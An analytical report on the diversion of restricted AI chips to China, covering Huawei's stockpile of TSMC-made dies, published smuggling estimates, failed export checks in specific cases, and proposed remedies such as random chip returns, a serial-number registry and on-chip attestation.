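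The teardowns of the 910C provide only indirect evidence about these numbers. TechInsights (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had completed its first analyses of the processor. In October it said it had found TSMC dies in multiple samples, along with older memory from the Korean makers Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). This contradicted a March report in Tom's Hardware that SMIC made the 910C's main die and that TSMC was not involved.

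Patel and colleagues had already written that every 910B and 910C acquired by the US government, TechInsights and others contained TSMC dies. Even a few such samples are informative, because if SMIC had made the dies for half of the processors, five picked at random would all have TSMC dies only about once in 32 tries. But laboratories buy samples from whoever will sell them, so these may come from only a few production batches. The samples are evidence that TSMC's share was large, but they don't establish the total.

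Notebookcheck reported TSMC's response that the 910C contained the die TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not one made more recently. If so, Huawei was drawing on old stock in 2025, and the halt to Sophgo's shipments had worked for this product.

### How long the stock lasted

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, describe the TSMC dies as a "die bank" that Huawei drew on through 2024 and 2025 while SMIC increased its own output. They estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. At one die per 910B and two per 910C, those shipments needed about 2 million dies, or roughly 2.4 million if a quarter of the 910Cs failed in packaging.

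Subtracting this from 2.9 million leaves 500,000 to 900,000 dies at the end of 2025, or more if SMIC supplied some of those already used. On the CSIS minimum, the stock would have nearly run out by then. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected it to run out within nine months, by about June 2026. Epoch AI also models Huawei using up its foreign stock in 2026. It expects Huawei to make about 430,000 more 910Cs that year, which would take 860,000 dies. The dies from Sophgo's orders therefore seem to have supplied Huawei's AI processor production for about two and a half years, mostly after TSMC stopped deliveries.

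Huawei had also stockpiled high-bandwidth memory, mostly from Samsung, and by late 2025 SemiAnalysis considered memory a tighter constraint than dies. Huawei's newer processor, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. Epoch AI says the dies are this small because Huawei now depends more on SMIC, whose less mature process ruins too many large ones.

Patel and colleagues believe that shell companies have also ordered Huawei's networking switches and a data-centre processor from TSMC, the processor on the more advanced 5-nanometre process. They report no teardown to support this. A teardown could establish which factory made the chips, but not who ordered them.

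### The inquiry and the unpaid penalty

In April 2025, two unnamed people told Reuters that TSMC could have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the Commerce Department's investigation. The EAR allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions that broke the rules, which would be $1 billion for transactions worth $500 million. This match does not confirm either figure, since both may come from the same calculation.

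A fine of that size would be more than three times the $300 million that the disk-drive maker Seagate paid in 2023. Seagate had shipped $1.1 billion worth of drives to Huawei, so it paid about a seventh of the maximum. In February 2026, Applied Materials received the legal maximum, a $252 million penalty on about $126 million worth of exports, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). It was the second-highest penalty that BIS (2026) has imposed. Applying the legal maximum to the TSMC estimates would produce a fine of $1 billion.

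The public record does not support 2025 statements by SemiAnalysis and Notebookcheck that the government was fining TSMC or had already done so. When Reuters published its report, the Commerce Department had taken no public action against the company. In August 2026 the House committee still described the $1 billion penalty as "potential". TSMC described the inquiry in almost the same words in its annual reports for 2024 and 2025, saying that it was cooperating with requests for information and could not guarantee that the authorities would find it had complied.

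TSMC has cut ties with other customers over similar concerns, according to the House committee, and is in dispute over how to classify other Chinese AI chips, such as Enflame's S60. If the Commerce Department charges TSMC, it would normally begin with a "proposed charging letter", which lists the dates and value of the alleged violations and gives the company 30 days to respond. The letter could include the first official figure for what TSMC sold to Sophgo.

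## Estimates of how many chips were diverted

No government has published a count of the restricted AI chips that have entered China. All of Sophgo's dies came from TSMC, so TSMC's order records could show how many there were. Smuggled Nvidia chips travelled through dozens of sellers and shell companies, so researchers have to estimate their total from scattered evidence. Grunewald and Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates about 140,000 chips for 2024. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s in total through the end of 2025. The true figures could be several times larger or smaller.

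Researchers convert chip counts to H100-equivalents because chips differ so much in computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that the conversion divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. By this measure, the 400 older A100s in the Tampa case equal 126 H100s, while one B200 counts as about two and a half.

### Why the known cases do not give the total

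The Departments of Commerce and Justice said in November 2026 that seventeen defendants in six investigations had been charged under the Trump administration over "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors. They did not list the investigations, but the total must depend on the Supermicro case. The Houston scheme, the EarthMade exports and the failed Thai orders together come to about $630 million, while Company-1's orders total $2.5 billion.

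These sums include shipments that BIS stopped and allegations that a jury may reject. They also leave out undetected schemes and cases that are not yet public. Cases can take years to become public. For example, prosecutors announced Lui's arrest about two years after his last alleged exports.

The number of cases also depends on how hard officials look for them. Grunewald and Fist counted six US export control officers for all of East, South and South-East Asia. BIS is now adding officers abroad, so it may find more cases even if smuggling falls.

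Searches of public records turn up far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months. It also traced 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, and warned that its findings almost certainly understate the problem. Seizures are small too. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes one consignment that the exporter had declared as electrical components.

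### Trade figures, prices and AI models

Customs statistics cover every declared shipment, so they can reveal trade that investigators have missed. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the EarthMade price of $280,000 a server, the $3.2 billion gap equals about 11,000 servers, or roughly 90,000 chips.

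Smuggling would explain the direction of the gap. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so an importer has little reason to hide them from Chinese customs, whereas the exporter has good reason to hide them from Malaysia's. But trade statistics also disagree for reasons unrelated to smuggling. Customs offices usually record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going, so a Malaysian-made server sold through Hong Kong can appear in only one country's figures.

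Sales into South-East Asia are weaker evidence of diversion. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reported that Malaysia imported $6.45 billion worth of graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI, in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* linked the surge to buyers hurrying to beat the AI Diffusion Rule. It also raised the question of whether Malaysia was building its own cloud industry or passing chips on to China, though both could be true.

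Grunewald and Fist made a similar argument about Singapore, which accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024. They doubted the region needed so many chips, since founders had started only 300 AI companies in South-East Asia since 2013, fewer than in Germany. Their argument is not very convincing, because a data centre in Malaysia can serve customers anywhere, including Chinese firms that could lawfully rent there at the time.

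Prices show how easily buyers can find smuggled chips, but not how many there are. According to Grunewald and Fist, smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more than lawful ones in the United States and arrived within weeks, which suggests a good supply. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that a rack of B300s cost $2.8 million on the black market by November 2026. That could mean that fewer chips were getting through, or that companies that could no longer rent abroad were bidding for the same supply.

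AI models are even weaker evidence of how developers got their chips, because nobody can tell from a finished model whether its developer smuggled, rented or lawfully bought them. Grunewald and Fist found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. But DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, which Chinese firms could buy lawfully until October 2023.

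### How the 2024 estimate works

Grunewald and Fist used the Chinese market to estimate the number of diverted chips, multiplying the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal had found more than 70 distributors advertising restricted chips, and the researchers' own searches of Chinese websites turned up about as many. Some of those distributors might be fake, and other sellers might not advertise, so the researchers assumed there were between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month.

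They ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws random values from such ranges and records the results. The middle of each range, taken as a geometric mean, gives a rough idea of the outcome:

75 vendors × 130 chips × 12 months = 117,000 chips a year

The published median of 140,000 is somewhat higher, probably in part because the model also includes a 20% chance that cloud companies acted as fronts for smugglers. In that scenario, one to ten companies each order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and divert 40% to 99% of them. The model's 90% range is about 20,000 to 800,000 chips.

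The estimate depends heavily on sales per vendor. News reports suggested that vendors each sold an average of only about 200 chips a year, the bottom of the assumed range. At that rate, 75 vendors would sell 15,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist set the top of the range much higher because reporters also described single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because large operators may escape notice. That is reasonable, but they acknowledge that journalists are also more likely to hear about large orders.

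They had one rough cross-check. On three Chinese websites they found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing:

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips

This is close to the model's result, but the researchers call the data "patchy and likely unreliable". Some listings may be fake, and several sellers may be offering the same stock.

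### How the estimate through 2025 works

Epoch AI made two estimates of the total, one from the chips leaving lawful channels and one from the chips on sale in China. For the first, it compiled allegations from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The alleged diversions total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two buyers, Company-1 with 141,000 and Megaspeed with 111,000, account for almost 90% of them.

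The Megaspeed figure comes from Bloomberg, which reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but that Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 could have been in China or in unopened boxes, so Epoch AI's model assumes that between zero and 50,000 were diverted. For Company-1, the model assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China.

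The model then reduces the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, treating about 80% as accurate. Finally, it divides by the share of smuggling that has come to light, which it puts at about 25%. With middle values throughout, the calculation looks like this:

- Company-1: 141,000 × 0.75 ≈ 106,000
- Megaspeed: 111,000 × 0.5 ≈ 55,000
- All other cases: about 30,000
- Total: 191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

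Epoch AI's own simulation gives a median of 530,000, with a 90% range from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate in the rough version gives a range almost as wide, from about 190,000 at a rate of 80% to about 1.5 million at a rate of 10%.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on studies of tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33%. It argues that chip smuggling should be easier to detect than some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. The EarthMade case supports the idea that Epoch AI's database was incomplete. At $280,000 a server, Lui's alleged exports would have contained about 8,600 chips, none of which are in the database, which was published six months before his arrest.

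For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors by sales per vendor, as Grunewald and Fist had done, but allowed for much larger sales between April and July 2025. During those months the United States blocked exports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and buyers turned to the black market. The Financial Times estimated that dealers sold more than $1 billion worth of restricted chips in about three months. According to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*, the newspaper relied on sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge.

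This approach gives a median of 700,000. Averaging the two simulations gives the main estimate of 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, and roughly a third of the computing power physically in China.

### Double counting, denials and motives

The same server can be counted twice, once in an American indictment when it leaves the manufacturer and again in a Chinese dealer's stock. The dealers in the Financial Times's reporting often sold Supermicro servers in the same months that Company-1 was allegedly sending them to China. Epoch AI avoids most of this double counting by averaging its two estimates instead of adding them. Some overlap may remain within the list of allegations, because dealers journalists interviewed could have bought from the larger schemes. Those dealers account for only about 9,000 of the 282,000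 H100-equivalents, so the effect is small.

A bigger weakness is that little of the list has been proved. Hsu's plea agreement covers 1,776 chips believed to have reached China, less than 1% of the total. Sun's later plea did not establish a number of chips.

The published estimates also share much of their evidence. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, projected the 2025 figure from the CNAS estimate for 2024, and the two years add up to about 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI based its resale model on CNAS's. The rough agreement among the three is therefore weak confirmation. The Malaysian trade gap is more independent, but it covers only one route.

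Nvidia used to say there was no evidence of diversion, but Jensen Huang gave up that position under oath in December 2026. Nvidia also argues that diverted servers fail without its support. This may be partly right, but it concerns how useful the chips are, not how many were diverted. Heim told The Wire China that schemes like Hsu's were unlikely to supply the clusters of 100,000 or more chips that leading developers need. He added that the quantities they supply could still suit research institutes or military users, who generally run simulations on smaller clusters.

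Almost everyone who supplies a number has a reason to want it higher or lower. Dealers may exaggerate their stock to attract customers, or understate their sales to avoid attention. Prosecutors benefit from a large headline figure. Grunewald and Fist used their estimate to argue for a 64% increase in BIS's budget, although they also published their model so that others could change its assumptions. Nvidia benefits from a low estimate, since a high one makes stricter rules on its sales more likely.

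### Smuggled, rented and licensed chips compared

In October 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP) expected Chinese companies to have the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s by the end of the year, according to a South Korean news report, *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존* (정, 2026). About 24% (1.1 million) would be rented in data centres abroad and about 22% (1 million) would be smuggled.

IFP's smuggled share is lower than Epoch AI's "third" partly because IFP includes rented chips in the total and Epoch AI does not. Excluding rented chips raises IFP's share to about 29%.

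Lawful sales of Nvidia chips to China since 2024 have been smaller. Epoch AI estimates that China imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s before the April 2025 ban. At the $23,000 a chip that Hsu agreed to pay in his second order, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in its third quarter of 2026 would amount to about 100,000 H200s, each of which counts as one H100 on this measure.

| Route | Approximate H100-equivalents | Period | Basis |
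|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled into China | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Through 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Smuggled into China | 1 million | Through 2026 | IFP, reported by 정 |
| Rented abroad | 1.1 million | End of 2026 | IFP, reported by 정 |
| H20s bought lawfully | 220,000 | 2024 to April 2025 | Epoch AI |
| H200s bought under licence | 100,000 | Third quarter of 2026 | Calculated from Nvidia's sales |

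Smuggling and renting therefore supplied about the same amount of computing power in 2026, each roughly three times as much as these two lawful channels combined. The two-point difference between smuggling and renting is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. Most of the rest of China's computing power came from Chinese-designed chips, including Huawei processors with TSMC-made dies, and from older lawful imports.

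The rental estimate is no easier to check than the smuggling one. The deals with INF Tech, Tencent in Osaka and ByteDance in Malaysia involve up to 53,000 Blackwell chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, adds 6,000 for Tencent in Indonesia. Even if ByteDance's plan went ahead in full, these deals would provide computing power equal to about 150,000 H100s, or one-seventh of IFP's figure. The supply of rentable chips is large enough for IFP's figure to be possible. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are commercially available.

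Renting was also growing faster. IFP expected that, if earlier trends continued, China would be renting 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, nearly a third of its total. The November rule makes that unlikely. The day after it took effect, DAMAC, an Emirati company that had reportedly supplied computing power to Alibaba, cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia. An operator that cannot get a licence may have to cut off its Chinese tenants in February 2027, but smuggled chips will keep working in China until they break or become obsolete.

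## Which checks failed, case by case

Once a smuggled chip is running in China, export officials can do little about it, so the useful checks come earlier. A seller or an official can ask for a signed statement naming the end user, look up who owns the buyer, judge whether the order suits the buyer's business, visit the site where the hardware should be, track the hardware after delivery, or confirm from an independent source who uses it. The table compares nine cases on these six checks.

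"Deceived" means someone made the check, but a false answer or a staged scene fooled them. "Not made" means no public record shows anyone making the check, though someone may still have made it. "Not required" means no rule at the time made anyone responsible for the check. "Nothing hidden" means the buyer's ownership was open, so a search would have found nothing new.

| Case and standing of the facts | End-user statement | Ownership | Plausibility of the order | Inspection | Custody after delivery | Identity of the real user |
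|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global (admitted by Hsu) | Deceived | Not made | Not made | Not required | Not required | Not made |
| Janford, Tampa (alleged) | Not made | Not made | Not made | Not made | Not required | Not made |
| ALX Solutions (alleged) | Not made | Not made | Not made | Not made | Not required | Not made |
| EarthMade (alleged) | Deceived | Not made | Not made | Unclear | Not required | Not made |
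| Thai orders, Georgia (alleged) | Deceived | Not made | Deceived | Sale stopped first | Sale stopped first | Worked |
| Company-1, Supermicro (alleged; one guilty plea) | Deceived | Nothing hidden | Deceived | Deceived | Not required | Not made |
| Megaspeed (under investigation; denied) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Partly refused | Not required | Unclear |
| Sophgo, TSMC (dies identified by teardown; front role alleged and denied) | Deceived | Nothing hidden | Not made | Not made | Not required | Not made |
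| Rentals abroad (reported; mostly lawful at the time) | Not required | Nothing hidden | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The table omits the prosecutions in Singapore and Keelung because little is public about what the sellers there checked. It also can't give a failure rate, because a check that works usually ends in a refused order that nobody outside the company hears about. The Georgia case is public only because the buyers allegedly kept trying.

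Buyers gave a false end-user statement, or allegedly did, in five of the nine cases, and the Singapore fraud charge would make six. The statement did not expose the scheme in any of them. These statements are still worth collecting because a signed false statement is good evidence afterwards, and Singapore's prosecutors have based their whole case on one.

In six cases, no public record shows anyone independently confirming who the real user was. The only known attempt was by the chip maker in the Georgia case, and that sale fell through. One success is weak evidence that such checks work, but the inquiry cost very little compared with the order.

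Nobody had a duty to track the hardware after delivery in any case where it was delivered. Visits to a buyer's site are on record in only two cases, Company-1 and Megaspeed, and the visitors did not establish in either case that the servers were there.

### Checks end at the first buyer

Each seller checked the party that signed the order, but the prohibited user was further down the supply chain. Lenovo questioned Hao Global but had no dealings with the Hong Kong company that was paying for the chips. Supermicro audited Company-1, but the alleged Chinese customers were one step further down the chain. TSMC dealt with Sophgo rather than the end user.

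The rules largely allowed this, since a sale inside the United States needs no licence. FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, calls this a significant loophole because Chinese firms operating in the United States can buy restricted chips freely. It recommends limiting these firms' access wherever they are and passing stronger due-diligence laws.

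The limit on access would not have stopped Hsu, because his company was American and he told Lenovo that the user was too. A due-diligence law might have stopped him if it had required Lenovo to contact the supposed user directly. The November 2026 rule moves in this direction for data centres.

### The evidence comes from the party being checked

The buyer writes the end-user certificate, supplies the lease, opens the warehouse and chooses who shows the inspectors round. In the Supermicro case, according to Avellar and Grunewald, one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection. They concede that most of the checks they propose also rely to some degree on documents or materials from the exporter or the chip's owner, which could be false. They argue that each check still adds cost and friction, and that these add up when several checks are combined.

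That defence works only if the checks rely on different sources. A certificate, a lease and a set of photographs from the same broker count as one source, because a person willing to forge the first will probably forge the rest. The chip maker's call to the Thai buyer was an independent check because the conspirators did not control the person who had to answer.

### A seller gains by not asking

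A seller can lose an order by asking an awkward question, but risks a penalty for not asking only if the chips are later traced and officials can show that the seller had "knowledge". According to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*, the maximum civil fine is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000 per violation. The BIS enforcement chief, David Peters, said such penalties were "not enough to punish and deter bad actors".

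A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a seller earns a profit of 20% on an order, and BIS would fine it twice the order's value if it were caught. The expected fine exceeds the profit only if the chance of being caught and fined is above 10%:

0.20 ÷ 2 = 0.10

If the profit is 50%, the chance would have to exceed 25%. Few sellers can believe the risk is that high. BIS has not announced a penalty against Lenovo, Supermicro, Nvidia or TSMC over the sales in the table, and the government has not charged any of them. The calculation leaves out criminal liability, lawsuits and the possible loss of export rights, which may matter more to a large company than a fine.

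Kessler, the head of BIS, testified to Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) that many businesses used to see export controls as a cost of doing business, and that this had changed. Total penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But the three civil settlements he named concerned chip-making equipment, design software, and micro-electronics and automotive software, so a server maker can learn little from them about the penalty for failing to question a reseller.

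### How many servers to test

An inspector doesn't have to examine every machine. Suppose that a buyer has a large stock of servers and has secretly sent 5% of them to China. The inspector picks 60 at random from the seller's shipping list and asks to see those particular machines. The chance that all 60 are still there is 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times, so the chance of finding at least one missing is:

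1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

Checking 60 servers gives about the same assurance for a stock of 9,000 as for one of 900. If only 1% were missing, the inspector would need to check about 300.

The inspector must choose from the list. Someone who picks among the machines standing in the warehouse can never pick one that has left.

The result also assumes that a missing server looks missing. If the buyer has put a replica with the right serial number in its place, the outcome depends on how often the test exposes a replica. Calling that chance d, the formula becomes:

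1 − (1 − 0.05 × d)^60

If the test always exposes a replica, the inspector has a 95% chance of finding at least one. The chance falls to 78% if the test works half the time, and to 26% if it works one time in ten. An inspector who only reads stickers may have no chance of finding a replica, however many servers are in the sample.

An auditor could have detected the alleged diversion at Company-1 by testing a small number of servers. At least a fifth of the company's orders over the two years, by value, had allegedly gone to China by mid-May 2025. If a fifth of the servers were missing, properly testing 14 machines chosen at random would have given a 95% chance of detecting at least one missing server. If all the real servers had gone by the August audit, switching on one or two machines might have been enough. An auditor with one day should therefore test a few machines thoroughly before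 reading the labels on thousands.

### What BIS can check

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, 54 before shipment and 1,786 after, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The checks covered every kind of controlled export, from aircraft parts to laboratory equipment, and BIS does not say how many concerned AI chips.

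Export control officers posted at embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of the checks. There were 12 of these officers in June 2025 (Axios, 2025), so each did about 135 checks a year, or about one every two working days. That pace leaves little time to test servers. By July 2026 BIS had 25 enforcement officials abroad, and it has asked for money to raise the number to 65.

Kessler described his enforcement unit as "spread too thin", with more cases and leads than it could handle. For fiscal 2026 it had 299 positions and a budget of $122 million, about a twentieth of the value of Company-1's orders. The administration's 2027 request would raise those to 669 positions and $301 million. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that funding for BIS as a whole roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024 while its funded positions rose from 403 to 585, and that BIS had no long-term plan for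 the staff it needed.

Two audits suggest that more staff would not solve every problem. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined checks on goods sent to China and Hong Kong. Over five fiscal years, BIS approved 642 post-shipment checks there, about one for every 14,600 of the 9.35 million exports. Ninety-nine of these checks were still open months or years later, and officers had never carried out 23 of the 99. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. In 13 cases, staff had failed to put a Chinese company on an internal watch list after an unsatisfactory result.

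The ratio makes coverage look worse than it is, because most exports are harmless and BIS picks the ones that look risky. But how well it picks them is in doubt. *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, deals with Russia and Belarus but describes the same process. It found specialists searching millions of shipping records by hand and with spreadsheets, which a senior official compared to finding a needle in a haystack. One specialist looked back 12 months and another up to five years.

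The same audit shows two weaknesses that matter for staged inspections. Specialists notify the foreign company, its government or both before a visit, which gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare. In 111 of the 157 checks that the auditors reviewed, the case system lacked the shipping records and the evidence gathered on site. Supervisors use that system to decide the final rating and rely on the inspector's trip summary, so they may have no photograph or serial number that could reveal a problem. BIS accepted most of the auditors' recommendations.

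### The law in transit countries

An American officer abroad has no police powers, and local law determines what happens after a visit raises suspicion. Singapore's fraud charges depend on a lie to the supplier, so a buyer who told the truth about reselling to China would be much harder to charge there.

Malaysia moved closer to the American position in July 2025, when its trade ministry began requiring a permit to export, transship or transit high-performance American AI chips. The requirement gives customs officers grounds under Malaysian law to stop a shipment, but they still have to recognise the chips when the exporter has declared them as something else.

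Supermicro and other server makers ship through Taiwan. In June 2026 Taiwan still did not consider unauthorised exports of AI chips to China a crime, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026), so prosecutors in Keelung had no such offence to charge in their August case. In October the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, confirmed that Taiwan would add AI servers and advanced chips to its list of controlled goods, which would make shipping them to China without permission a crime under the Foreign Trade Act. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 also reports, in *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實：AI晶片違規輸中恐負刑責* (2026), that the restrictions may cover all customers in China instead of only blacklisted firms such as Huawei.

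The maximum penalty would be five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. The fine is about a third of the price of one server in the EarthMade indictment, so any deterrent would have to come from the prison term. Kung gave no starting date. In early November the ministry was still only planning to align its rules with the American ones, according to Chuang (2026), *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*.

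Taiwan made the commitment in a trade agreement with the United States. BIS has helped negotiate similar clauses that oblige several countries to align their controls and cooperate on enforcement. If each transit country made chip diversion a crime under its own law, its police could act on a tip without waiting for an American indictment.

### Random returns and a chip registry

Avellar and Grunewald propose several checks that could start within about a year and need no new hardware. In the most promising one, BIS or an auditor would draw serial numbers at random, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would verify the chips and return them. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation.

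This solves much of the replica problem, because the examiner can power up the chip on a bench, away from the owner's staff. The sampling arithmetic then applies in full, and 60 requests would very probably expose a buyer who had diverted 5% of its stock. Requests also work for chips in storage, so Megaspeed would have had to open its crates itself or explain why it could not.

The burden on honest owners seems small. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre, whose operators replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults. BIS could lend owners a spare while the original is away. The burden falls more on the diplomatic posts, which would need secure storage and staff able to recognise a swapped serial number. To limit this burden, the two researchers suggest beginning in places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.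 They rate the method highly effective, but nobody has tried it on chips. The deadline makes cheating harder but not impossible.

Return requests depend on knowing who should have which chip, so Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to keep a central registry of serial numbers and owners, ideally including resales outside the United States. The registry would supply the missing custody check, because BIS could look up any serial number that surfaced, as some did in the Chinese loan filings, and see the last declared owner.

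A diverter can report a false owner or none. But a false entry names somebody whom BIS can ask for the chip, and BIS would learn something if it found that the owner had vanished. If Hsu kept his stock registered to a Texas address, BIS would learn about Hao Global's customers no sooner unless it also sent return requests to owners inside the United States. The proposal concentrates on exported chips, and BIS might need new powers to cover domestic sales. Foreign resellers may also refuse to report, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that every government would make them.

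### Ownership searches and accredited auditors

Exporters mostly collect documents from a customer and sometimes compare them with a business register. For high-risk orders, Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters identify the buyer's beneficial owners, directors and large shareholders, and look up the names in commercial databases of corporate links. They rate this as only moderately effective because the databases may have gaps and miss a well-hidden owner.

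The cases suggest that a better ownership search would help less than its popularity implies. Company-1, Sophgo and the operators that rented to Chinese firms do not appear to have concealed who owned them. Fortune Global did have obscure ownership, but it was not Lenovo's customer. A better search is most useful when the seller must also run it on the next party in the chain.

BIS has tried to give ownership more weight. In September 2025 it issued a rule extending its end-user controls to affiliates of certain listed companies, then postponed it for a year, to November 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

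Checking the buyer's line of business is even cheaper, and would have flagged a Tampa property company buying AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check low because the next front company can describe itself as a data-centre firm. EarthMade, a real computer reseller, would have passed the check.

BIS has too few people to review all this, so the two researchers would let accredited private auditors do much of it, though no accreditation scheme exists yet. An auditor would confirm that an exporter had actually questioned its customers, and software would compare the reports with shipping records to find large buyers with no report. The comparison is valuable because it uses data the seller cannot quietly leave out.

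The Supermicro case, which allegedly involved a "friendly" auditor, suggests that the reliability of audits would depend heavily on who picks and pays the auditor. If exporters or their customers choose from a list, auditors will have a reason to be lenient. BIS could avoid this by assigning auditors at random and re-inspecting some of the sites they pass.

Auditors could also deal with rentals, where return requests don't help because the chips are where they should be. Avellar and Grunewald describe an audit of the computing work a cloud provider sells to each customer, calculated from the number of chips, their peak speed, how long they ran and how heavily the customer used them. The November rule, which came after they wrote, limits the capacity supplied rather than the work done, so an auditor now needs only the number and type of chips allotted to each customer. A customer can still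 spread its demand over several providers. To catch that, the providers would have to share information, as banks do to fight fraud.

### Paying informants

Tips from outside the formal checks gave investigators key leads in two of the largest cases, Operation Gatekeeper and the Singapore fraud case. Warehouse workers, drivers and sales staff can see what an end-user certificate conceals. Any member of Gong's alleged group chat could have reported the relabelling. A reward large enough to make up for losing a job would encourage such reports and make recruitment riskier for smugglers, because anyone they hired could report them.

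No reward programme of the kind Grunewald favours has yet produced results for chips. BIS already has more leads than its agents can follow, and rewards would attract false or trivial reports along with good ones. Without more investigators, rewards could mainly add to the backlog.

### The baseline for on-chip mechanisms

A registry, random returns and a few properly tested servers would probably have exposed Company-1 while shipments were still under way, and could have shown what Megaspeed's crates contained. These checks would have done little about Sophgo's dies, which never entered the trade in finished Nvidia chips, and nothing about lawful rentals. They also depend on officials, auditors and embassies acting quickly in many countries, which BIS has struggled to achieve with its existing checks.

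An on-chip mechanism has to improve on this combination, since improving on today's paperwork is too easy a test. If a chip could prove its identity remotely, inspectors wouldn't have to travel, owners wouldn't need a courier, and BIS could repeat the test every day. Whether that is worth the cost depends on how hard the proof is to fake and how many chips, including those already sold, can provide it.

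## Chips that prove their identity and location

Nvidia's H100 and B200 can already prove their identity on request by performing a calculation that depends on a secret stored inside the chip. A replica server with the right sticker cannot do this. The feature lets customers check that rented hardware is genuine before sending it confidential data. Export officials could use it to learn whether a chip still exists and, by timing the reply, roughly where it is.

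### How attestation works

Attestation relies on a pair of linked keys. The chip keeps one key secret and uses it to sign messages. Anyone with the other, the public key, can check a signature but cannot produce one. A check has four steps:

1. The maker gives every chip its own secret key and records which public key belongs to which chip.
2. A verifier sends the chip a challenge, a long random number that nobody has used before.
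3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature.
4. The verifier tests the signature with the public key on record. If they match, the reply came from something that holds that chip's secret key.

The number has to be new each time. Otherwise an owner could record one good reply and play it back after selling the chip.

Attestation can check more than a chip's identity. The procedure in NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*, written for H100 servers, also covers the switches that connect the chips, the mode they run in, and digests of each device's firmware and settings, called "measurements." Intel (2026) offers remote attestation for the H100 and the B200, two of the three models that Company-1 allegedly bought for customers in China.

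Inspectors could start using attestation without a new law. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors read serial numbers as a quick screen, then confirm the result by running attestation on a powered-on chip.

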